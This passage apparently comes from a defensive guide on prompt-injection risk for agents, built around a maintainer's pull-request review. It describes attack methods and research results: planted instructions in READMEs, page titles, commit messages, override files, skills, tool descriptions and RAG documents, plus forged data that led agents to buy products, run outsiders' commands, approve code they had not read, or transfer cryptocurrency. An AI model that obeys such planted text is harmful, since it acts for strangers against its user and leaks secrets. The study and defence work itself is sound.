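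To fill in the second column, she asks whether an outsider (anyone outside the project and the harness's vendor) could have written any of the passage. Suppose she switched to the pull request's branch before starting the agent, so the harness loaded that branch's instruction file and recent commit messages. The contributor could have written both. The contributor also wrote the text of the pull request, and can influence the test output because the tests run the contributor's code. Suppose also that the tools come with the harness, she wrote the skills herself, and the saved notes come from sessions in which the agent read only her own work.

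| Part | Tokens | Share of the context | Tokens open to outsiders | Share of the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (p) | 100 | 0.25% | 0 | 0% |
| Incoming data (d) | 7,000 | 17.5% | 7,000 | 100% |
| Stored knowledge (k) | 15,000 | 37.5% | 2,000 | 13.3% |
| Interaction history (h) | 17,400 | 43.5% | 12,000 | 69% |
| Disputed | 500 | 1.25% | 500 | 100% |
| **Total** | **40,000** | **100%** | **21,500** | **53.75%** |

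Outsiders could have written 21,500 tokens, more than half of what the model reads. This figure counts whole passages, so it includes some text the contributor doesn't control, such as the date and current folder in the disputed row and the account name in the tool results. That makes it somewhat too high. But it may also leave out some outsider text, because it counts the 3,900 tokens of the agent's own messages and calls as the model's work. The model wrote many of them after reading the pull request and may have repeated parts of it.

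If the maintainer had only the column for parts, she might treat incoming data as untrusted and everything else as safe. She would then check 7,000 tokens and overlook another 14,500, two thirds of the text that an outsider could have written. If she started the agent from the main branch, the harness would load an instruction file and commit messages that the project had already accepted, and the text this contributor could have written would fall to 19,000 tokens, or 47.5%. The column for parts wouldn't show this difference, assuming that the files on the main branch are the same length.

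The column for writers has the opposite weakness. The project's instruction file and the test output both get a "yes" in it, although they reach the model by different routes and need different precautions. She can keep the contributor's version of the instruction file out of the context by starting the agent on another branch. But the test output will come from the contributor's code whichever branch she starts on, because she has to run that code as part of the review.

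## Who can write to the prompt and the incoming data

So far the maintainer has asked only whether an outsider could have written any part of a passage. To protect the agent, she also needs to know who that outsider might be and which words they control. Both depend on rules outside the agent, such as who may post in a channel or comment on a pull request.

### People who can write the prompt

Many threat models assume that only the user writes the prompt. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace an agent's unauthorized actions, describes an agent as

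y = F(q, C)

where q is the user's query, C is the external context and y is the resulting tool calls. It treats the user as trusted and everyone who supplies C as untrusted. That is reasonable for a maintainer typing at her own computer, but other people's words can also arrive as q.

In a shared channel, such as a Discord server, a bot may take requests from every member. If the maintainer set up her agent to answer comments on pull requests, anyone allowed to comment could write its prompt, unless the harness checked the commenter's permissions first. A user may also paste in a stranger's text, such as the bug report discussed earlier, without reading all of it. Some chat assistants can be opened through a web link with a request already filled in. Whoever made the link wrote the prompt, although it looks like an ordinary user message in the log.

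On a public service, the user may be the attacker. Some people use direct prompt injection to get around a model's safety training or to extract the developer's system prompt. *What Guides the Agent?* assumes that the user is trusted, which does not hold in these cases.

### A transfer triggered by a reply on X

Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on the social network X and gave it a wallet on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The agent's task was to post and engage with replies. One reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH to the writer's "other account", and the agent did. The researchers then repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, where the agent sent real money.

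The paper classifies the reply as incoming data (d), since it came from an outside website. But it could also count as the prompt (p), because it was addressed to the agent, asked for something, and was the message the agent was answering at that step. ElizaOS's instructions for X, as printed in the paper, support the second reading because they tell the model to include an action whenever the current post asks for one of the available actions. Legitimate users can also request transfers through X, so the channel alone doesn't distinguish them from strangers.

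Whether the reply counts as p or d determines how much the agent should trust it, even though the model receives the same words either way. Under the usual threat model, the agent should follow instructions in the reply if it is p. If it is d, the agent may answer it but shouldn't move money because of it.

Patlan and colleagues then put tags around the posts and told the model to treat the tagged text as data. This stopped the attack except when the agent's history contained a recent genuine transfer by the owner. The revised instructions still told the model to act on requests in the post, which conflicted with the instruction to treat it as data.

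A bot that talks to strangers should treat their messages as requests only for certain actions. Anyone on X may ask the bot a question, but only the wallet's owner, or someone the owner has authorized, should be able to order a transfer. An inventory can list replies on X as d, name "any X user" as the writer, and note separately which actions those users may request.

### Instructions in web pages, emails and files

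Anyone who can put text where the agent will look can write to the incoming data. For a web page, that includes the site's owner and everyone who can post a review or comment there. Anyone who knows an email address can write to its inbox. On most public code projects, anyone with an account can comment on an issue (a bug report or request on the project's site). A tool result can contain text from whoever wrote the file, database entry or program that the tool read or ran.

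According to *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between requests, prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as ordinary language. A sentence in an email can therefore have the same form as a sentence from the user.

Where a model finds an instruction affects how likely the model is to obey it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical instructions in different places while agents worked on long tasks. They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the planted text, so a low rate of obeying doesn't mean the agent missed it. The ranges below cover different attack goals, such as stealing data or sending phishing messages.

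| Task and model | Where the instruction was | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | README file | 0–86% |
| | TODO file | 0–61% |
| | Data file | 0–30% |
| | Code file | 0–19% |
| Office work, GPT-5.4 | GitHub | 0–23% |
| | Slack | 0–17% |
| | Confluence | 0–9% |
| | Jira | 0% |
| General tool use, GPT-4o | Web pages and reviews | 55–64% |
| | Files and bank transactions | 38–48% |
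| | Calendar | 37–49% |
| | Cloud drive | 13–50% |
| | Email | 19–36% |

On average, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. A README normally contains instructions for setting up and using a project, so another instruction there looks less out of place. The test may also have exaggerated the difference, because every coding task began with a request to skim the project's documentation.

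The ranking varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in cloud documents and calendars, and it opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs. So the maintainer can't assume that a source fairly safe with one model will be safe with another.

When an attack on GPT-5.4 failed in the general tool-use tests, the agent ignored the attacker's instruction in 66.8% of cases and explicitly rejected it in the other 33.2%. GPT-4o explicitly rejected it in just 0.7% of cases. A user may therefore never learn that someone tried to attack the agent.

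In the pull request review, the contributor can change the README and add comments to the code, as well as write the description.

### Text in page metadata

A web page has a title and often a short description that search engines and chat programs use for previews. Many assistants fetch this metadata automatically when a message contains a link. The page's owner can therefore put text into the agent's context even if the user never asked the agent to read the page.

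*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, tested whether such text could make an agent leak a secret. The user asked the agent to summarize a page. The researchers placed an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and recorded whether the agent sent any of the secret to a server they controlled. They ran 480 trials with one small model, qwen2.5:7b, varying whether the link led directly to the page and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in fragments.

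The agent contacted the server in 423 trials (88%). When the link was direct and the secret was sent whole, the attack succeeded in every trial with the title, body or link text, and in 96.7% of trials with the description. Asking for the secret in fragments lowered the success rates to between 60% and 90%, depending on the setup. In 120 control trials with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

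In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so checking the answer would have missed most of the leaks, which were visible only in the network traffic.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls. They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Tests with newer models suggest the opposite, at least for well-known attacks. When Choi and colleagues tried 935 existing injection attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2, 0.2% succeeded. The 88% reported by Lan and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate for current large models, but their study does show that an injection in a page's title can work as well as one in its body.

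### False data that looks trustworthy

An attacker can also steer an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose the maintainer tells the agent to apply only fixes suggested by other maintainers. A stranger could then post a comment that the model mistakes for a maintainer's. The agent would still be following the maintainer's instruction, but it would be wrong about who wrote the comment.

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They write the model's output, a tool call or an answer, as LLM(I, D), where I is the instructions and D is the data, split into D_T and D_U as before. The attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted data, so D_U becomes D_U ‖ D_A.

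In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side is the model's output for the context it actually received, and the right side is what it would have output if the attacker had been able to write to the instructions. The attack succeeds when the two are almost the same.

In agent data injection, the model treats the attacker's text as trusted data:

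LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The agent's instructions are the same with or without the attack, so defences that look for hidden commands may find nothing. The attacker's text can be just a false author's name or a false record of something the agent did earlier.

*SPA* distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the tools an agent uses or their order, from attacks on data flow, which pass the attacker's values to a sensitive tool. Forged data can do both. A false identifier can make the agent act on the wrong item, and a false record of a tool call can make it skip a check.

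### Why a model misreads the boundaries

Tools often return data in JSON, a text format that puts quotation marks around field names and text values, and braces around each record. Characters that mark such boundaries are called delimiters. If a comment contains a quotation mark, the software escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it, which shows that the mark is part of the comment.

In an ordinary program, a parser reads such a format by following exact rules. An escaped quotation mark never ends a value, so a stranger can't create a second comment by typing something that looks like one. Escaping works against older attacks on databases and web pages because those attacks depend on exactly the right delimiters.

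A language model doesn't apply those rules exactly when it reads the same text. It infers the structure from patterns learned in training, so it may treat text that only resembles a new record as one. The tool returned one comment by a stranger, but the model may read it as two, the second by a maintainer.

In Choi and colleagues' JSON tests, GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 41.8% of cases when the quotation marks were escaped. Replacing them with dollar signs, which don't delimit strings in JSON, only lowered the rate to 38.8%. Whether the forged record was complete mattered more. Across the six models tested, complete forged records succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases and incomplete ones in 11.8–20.0%.

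### How often forged data succeeded

Choi and colleagues published these results in July 2026. They gave each model data like that returned by tools and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. They wrote 112 test cases in JSON, covering emails, calendars, cloud files, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. Another 45 used a text version of a web page in which every button has an identifier. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's false value in its answer.

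| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81.2–84.8% of the JSON questions and 97.8–100% of the web-page questions correctly. The web-page attacks could use the real delimiters because the web agents in the study don't escape them, which may explain some of their higher success rates.

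The researchers also tested complete agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, Slack and travel tools. All the agents used GPT-5.2. The team added 108 forged-data attacks and compared them with AgentDojo's existing 935 instruction attacks. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.0–0.7% of cases, whichever defence they used. The results for forged data were very different:

| Defence | Success of forged data |
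|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Second model that compares actions with the request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Separate model plus tracking of where data goes | 23.1% |
| Rules limiting tools and their inputs | 22.2% |
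| Separate model plus strict tracking | 0.0% |

The filter caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. Strict tracking stopped every forgery, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without added defence. The 23.1% for normal tracking is partly due to a bug, which Choi and colleagues reported to the tool's developers.

Random codes in field names worked better in the simpler tests, where they cut attack success on JSON to 0.0–3.0%. In the agent tests, most attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total. Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text also blocked most of the simpler attacks, but it damaged web addresses and file paths and reduced accuracy on harmless JSON questions to 67.9–72.3%.

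The 935 instruction attacks behind the 0.7% figure were already public, whereas the forgeries behind the 50.0% figure were new, so the gap doesn't show that models are now immune to injected instructions. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tried them on GPT-5.4 in 30 test cases. A third succeeded, while three standard attack templates failed every time. A low success rate for known attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well new ones would work.

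### The agents affected

Choi and colleagues also attacked real products, including three web agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In one test, a user asked for a summary of product reviews. One review contained a fake button for reading more, which carried the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to open more reviews and bought the product instead. The attacker could predict the identifier because these agents numbered page elements in order. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack because it gave elements random identifiers.

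The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a command recommended in an issue comment that an outsider had forged to look like a maintainer's. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender. When connected to Slack, Claude Code attributed a stranger's message to a channel administrator.

The same three coding agents also failed at a task very similar to the maintainer's. A user asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. The pull request's description contained text imitating an earlier tool call and its result, which showed a harmless change. The agent concluded from this that it had already read the changed lines, so it merged the real, malicious change without fetching it.

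The maintainer's agent only writes a review, so the same attack would produce a favourable verdict on code the agent hadn't read. She can check for this by comparing the review with the harness's record of tool calls. If the agent fetches the changed lines in a separate call, that call should appear in the record, whereas an imitation of it would appear only as text inside the description.

Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help. The coding agents showed a confirmation message before running a command or merging, but the model that wrote the explanation had already been misled. One message described the command as a maintainer's suggestion. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without identifying the element.

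Keeping data formats secret also offers limited protection, because agents often show tool results on screen. The researchers also got several models to reveal formats that the providers' servers had added. They reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of writing.

### Developers' figures from 2026

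AI developers publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison, from Anthropic's July card, of the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
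| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The test came from the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic published the comparison and its own models came out best, so independent replication would be useful.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the 15-attempt rate would be 1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 38%. The measured rate is lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts at those achieve little. For a stranger who can post many comments or send many emails, the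 15-attempt rate is the closer estimate.

Results also depend on where the agent works and on the software around the model. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports the largest gains in resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A developer who uses Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's safeguards shouldn't rely on the 0.5% figure.

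OpenAI's cards are hard to compare with these. The GPT-5.5 card covers only tests of known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported low failure rates for direct injection but higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This suggests that incoming data needs more attention than the prompt in an agent like the maintainer's.

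Outside tests have been less reassuring than the best figures in the cards. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least once. The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a public AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He thinks developers' training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

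None of this rules out forged data, and Choi and colleagues' paper has no results for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

### Questions to ask about each field

A web page, email or pull request usually mixes text from several people with values that a service adds. The maintainer should therefore assess it field by field. For each field, she can ask:

1. Who chooses the value, and does the service check it or only pass it on?
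2. Who can change it later?
3. How much text does it accept, and does the tool escape or remove any characters?
4. Will the user see it, or does it reach only the model?
5. Does the agent use it to decide whom or what to believe? If so, could text in another field imitate it?
6. What could the agent do immediately after reading it?

The first question matters even for fields that look like metadata. In Git, the version-control system that most code projects use, contributors can enter any name as the author of a change. A tool may report that name accurately even though nobody has checked it, so the name belongs to D_U. The account name on the hosting site is more reliable because the person had to log in. But people choose their own account names, and a stranger could pick one that resembles a maintainer's.

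For the pull request, the answers might look like this:

| Field | Who chooses the value | What the site checks | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | The contributor | Length | An instruction, or a forged comment or tool result |
| Comment | Usually anyone with an account | Length and permission to comment | An instruction, or a second comment under another name |
| Account name | The account's owner | The login | A name similar to a maintainer's |
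| Author name in the change | The contributor | Usually nothing, unless the change has a digital signature | A real maintainer's name |
| Changed lines | The contributor | Nothing about their meaning | An instruction in a code comment |
| Test output | The project's tests and the contributor's code | Nothing about its truth | A false report that all tests passed |

The contributor's code can print text while the tests run, including text that looks like the test program's own report. The maintainer might mistake this text for independent evidence about the code. She can get a more reliable result if the harness reads the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and if she checks that the contributor hasn't changed the tests. Even then, malicious code could interfere with the test program, so a pass doesn't prove that the change is safe.

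## Who can write to the stored knowledge

Roughly speaking, only the developer can write the built-in system prompt, but outsiders can write to most other kinds of stored knowledge (k). For example, the title, description and changed lines of a pull request reach the maintainer's agent as incoming data, but other parts of the same pull request can reach it as stored knowledge, because harnesses also load instruction files, settings, file names and commit messages from the project's folder.

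| Kind | Possible outside writers | When it loads | Role | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in system prompt | None, unless someone compromises the vendor | Launch | System | Nothing |
| Project settings | Contributors to the project | Launch | Depends on the setting | The file, if she opens it |
| Project instruction files | Contributors | Launch, or when the agent reaches their folder | User or system | The file, if she opens it |
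| File names and commit messages | Contributors | Mostly at launch | User or system | Sometimes only the start of a long message |
| Skills | Publishers and contributors | Description early, body on use | Description: usually system. Body: often tool | The skill's name |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs or publishes the tool | On connecting to the tool, or when the agent looks it up | Usually system | The tool's name |
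| Document collections | Anyone who can add or edit a document | When a search finds a match | Depends on the harness | The answer, perhaps with source titles |

### System prompt and settings

Some harnesses let a project file replace part of the system prompt. Li and colleagues found that Qwen Code loads such a file from the project's folder into the system role, and Pi-mono looks for similar files. Anyone who can change the project can edit them.

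Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode read settings from the project's folder as well as the user's home folder. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the settings can contain instructions that go straight into the context. They can also name the folders the harness loads tools, skills and memory files from, so a one-line change may bring in a folder full of new text.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings can define hooks, which are commands the harness runs at certain moments, such as before a tool call. A hook works even if the model never reads it, so the marker test described earlier would miss it. The maintainer has to read the settings file to find hooks.

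### Instruction files in a project

Galster and colleagues found that 90.6% of repositories configured for agentic tools include an instruction file for coding agents, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how developers review these files. The study also cites tests in which such files didn't significantly improve an agent's success rate and raised its running cost by more than 20%.

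A maintainer may know what her own instruction file contains and still not know which files the harness will load. The rules differ between harnesses:

| Loading rule | Harnesses | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Search upwards from the starting folder to the top of the project | Claude Code, Codex | Files in parent folders load too |
| Search downwards through subfolders at launch | Gemini CLI | A file deep in the project loads although nobody has opened its folder |
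| Load a folder's file when the agent touches that folder | Claude Code, Goose, Gemini CLI | A downloaded package can bring its own instructions |
| Follow references from one file to another | Claude Code, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI, Goose | One added line can load several more files |
| Choose one file when several serve the same purpose | Codex, Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Pi-mono | Adding a file can keep another one out |

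Under the last rule, the agent looks for file names in a fixed order. Hermes Agent, for example, first looks for a file with its own name, and if it finds one, it ignores the more widely used AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. OpenCode and Pi-mono give AGENTS.md priority over CLAUDE.md. The Codex override file described earlier works the same way.

Some harnesses load project instruction files as user text, and others load them as system text. Gemini CLI normally loads them in the system role but uses the user role for those it finds during a task. Both roles give the text more authority than it would have if the agent had opened the same file with a tool, because the contents would then have arrived in the tool role, which has the least authority.

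### File names and commit messages

Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline give the model a list of the project's files and folders in the user role. A file name can be long enough to hold a sentence, so whoever names a file can add text to the model's context without putting anything suspicious in the file itself.

Claude Code's launch commands collect the five commit messages mentioned earlier, the current branch, and the names of files with uncommitted changes. All of this goes into the system role. Kimi CLI gives recent commits and branch information to a subagent that explores the project.

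Contributors write the commit messages and choose many of the file names. Harness developers may have thought of these as facts about the user's computer, like the date and the operating system. The maintainer may also see less of this text than the model does, because GitHub's default view cuts off a long commit subject. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, the instruction came after the cutoff.

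### How an unmerged pull request gets into k

If the maintainer or an automatic workflow starts the agent on the contributor's branch, the harness loads that branch's instruction files, settings and environment information, as in the earlier token count. This happens before the maintainer decides whether to merge, so rejecting the pull request doesn't undo the influence its text had on the review.

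Li and colleagues tested this with Codex on a web server project. In their scenario, Codex reviewed every pull request automatically, and the workflow merged those it judged correct. The maintainers' instruction file required agents to run the full tests and never pass data from web requests to the command line. A malicious pull request added a diagnostics feature that passed such data to the command line, along with an override file with an instruction to skip the folder containing the new code. Codex loaded the override instead of the maintainers' file, found no vulnerability and approved the change.

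When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw and asked for changes. The review workflow's instructions were identical both times, so the comparison is good evidence that the override file caused the approval. The paper doesn't report how often the attack succeeds.

A contributor can place an instruction file for Gemini CLI many folders down, where a reviewer is unlikely to look. In a related demonstration, the user checked the instruction file at the top of a repository and those in its obvious subfolders before starting the agent. Gemini CLI still found and loaded a malicious instruction file among what looked like automatically generated build files.

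Commit messages are a third route, which works even if every changed line is harmless. In the demonstration with Claude Code, the maintainer had already merged the pull request and was asking for formatting fixes, but the harness would load the messages the same way if she started it on the unmerged branch.

The user's request can affect how dangerous a planted file is. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned repository files with Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and the agent was least likely to warn the user, when the user had asked it to run tests. Codex was the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Our maintainer's agent runs the tests as part of its review, so it is doing the riskiest task in that study.

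Real-world attempts have been less successful. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI agents and replayed it offline against five current models. Four never followed an injected instruction, but the fifth, a small, fast model, did in about one case in five. Developers tend to choose such models for agents that run on every new issue, where strangers can write freely. Removing hidden comments stopped all the attacks but also removed every legitimate hidden instruction.

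### How a harness chooses between skills

A skill is written either by the user or by someone else who published it. The user may install a published skill from a public registry, but it can also arrive inside a project or a downloaded archive. Nine of the twelve harnesses load skills from one shared folder in the user's home directory, so a skill installed there for one agent may reach several others.

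Most harnesses put skill descriptions in the system role, but Claude Code puts them in the user role and Codex in the developer role. Claude Code also looks for more skills while it works, searching upwards from each folder it touches, so a description can enter the context mid-task without the user installing anything.

When two skills have the same name, OpenCode and OpenClaw keep the one they find last, while Goose keeps the first. OpenClaw searches the user's home folder before the project's folder, so a project's skill can replace the maintainer's own. Kimi CLI ranks whole folders and uses only the highest-ranked one that exists, even if it is empty. An outsider who can add an empty, higher-ranked folder can therefore remove skills from the context without writing any text.

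Claude Code also lets a skill contain commands. When the agent uses the skill, the harness runs them and inserts their output into the text. Li and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a user who wanted a blog like one she had seen. Her agent downloaded the site's source files and read one, and Claude Code automatically loaded a skill from the same archive. The attacker's command ran only when the agent decided that the skill was relevant and used it. She didn't get another approval request because she had already allowed the program that the command used.

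### Audits of public skill registries

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran these in isolated environments with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. After reviewing those by hand, they judged 157 malicious, about 0.16% of the total. One actor had published 54.1% of the malicious skills, mostly imitations of known brands. The registries removed all 157.

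Other audits have also found small shares:

- *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious ones, or roughly 0.27%. Of these, 262 were previously unknown and came from three registries that claim to check skills for security.
- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered about 134,000 skills in three marketplaces and found 82 that concealed an attack behind a legitimate-looking function.

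The share of malicious skills in a single registry has at times been much higher. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, making up about 20% of its contents.

These counts depend heavily on what the researchers call malicious. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked Liu and colleagues' 157 skills and agreed that only 95 were malicious. They judged the rest risky, ambiguous or harmless. Duplicates also inflate the numbers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious ClawHub skills from 50 accounts, but Yang and colleagues were left with 193 after removing copies and confirmed 148 of those as malicious.

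*MalSkillBench* also found that few real skills attacked through prompt injection. A context inventory won't reveal an attack in a skill's bundled code, because the model may run that code without reading it first.

Registries increasingly use automatic scanners, but the two that Liu and colleagues audited had none when Yang and colleagues surveyed them. The best overall of the scanners in use missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. That false alarm rate is a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. If 160 of a registry's 100,000 skills were malicious, close to the share in the January audit, the scanner would catch about 152 of them and also flag nearly 17,800 harmless skills. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be right.

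Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found conflicting verdicts on 23,702. In a smaller, human-reviewed sample, the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that deserved a warning. User ratings helped little, because 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had neither a star nor a comment.

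An honest author can also accidentally write a skill that an attacker can exploit. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Risky installation commands, such as downloading a program and running it unchecked, appeared 6.6 to 22.8 times as often in the skills' instructions as in their installation scripts. The harness doesn't run those scripts automatically, but the model reads the instructions every time it uses the skill.

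The researchers also had a live agent use 200 of the flagged skills while it processed content with planted instructions. The agent executed the attacker's command with 48.5% of the skills, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases, the agent's own command line ran the attacker's text before the skill started. Fixing the skills alone would therefore have prevented few of these attacks.

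### Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. The operator of an MCP server writes this description and can change it after the user has approved the tool. The user often sees only the tool's name. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, notes that the interface may hide instructions that the model still reads.

The security company Invariant Labs described this kind of attack, called tool poisoning, in April 2025. The malicious tool doesn't have to run. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the tool's description enters the context when the harness registers the server, and can then influence how the agent uses other tools. Some harnesses load only tool names at that point, so the attacker can do much less until the agent looks the tool up.

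An early benchmark, MCPTox, contained 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. More capable models were often easier to exploit in its tests, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). The benchmark measured whether a model requested the attacker's action, not whether the action then took place.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the tools. They connected each agent to one legitimate server and one malicious one, and set up another server to record any stolen data. They combined 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Twenty-six of the scenarios used the tool's description, and the others used channels such as its input fields or results.

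Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases, but "success" covered three outcomes. In 64.9% of the successful cases, the agent called the attacker's tool but the researchers recorded no contact with the attacker's server. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted that server, and in the remaining 12.1%, it delivered a secret. The agent therefore leaked a secret in about 2.8% of all cases counted.

The model affected attack success rates far more than the framework did. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve frameworks were between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, and AG2's was 4.6% because it limits how tools run.

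These results don't suggest that greater capability always makes a model more vulnerable. The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in only 8 of 530 cases, and the model explicitly refused in 223. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes sent the data even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording helped only partly. A scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions. They also filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all five.

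A tool with a harmless description can still do harm, because the model reads the description while the computer runs the code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools and to add malicious code to 5,727 real ones. With commercial models, each malicious tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents on average. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. A malicious tool runs with the agent's access to files, so it can also plant false entries in the agent's memory or document collection.

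### Poisoned document collections

Many agents search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the collection is a public wiki, almost anyone may be able to write to it. Writing to a company's internal collection usually requires an employee's access, unless the collection also includes customer emails or copies of outside web pages.

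The search typically converts the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the documents by similarity:

s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d))

Here q is the question, d is a document, f_Q and f_D are the conversions, and sim measures how close the results are. The harness passes on the K documents with the highest scores. A planted document has to be one of them and then has to change the answer, so its chance of success is

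P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(steers the answer | retrieved)

If the search returned a planted document for 80% of the relevant questions and the model accepted its claim half the time, the attack would succeed in 40% of cases. (These figures are invented.)

PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2025) built each planted text from two parts. The first resembled the expected question so that the search would find it, and the second supported the attacker's answer. Five such texts per question gave a success rate above 90%, according to *TRIS* (2026), a later paper on defences. AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) poisoned agents' memories and knowledge bases.

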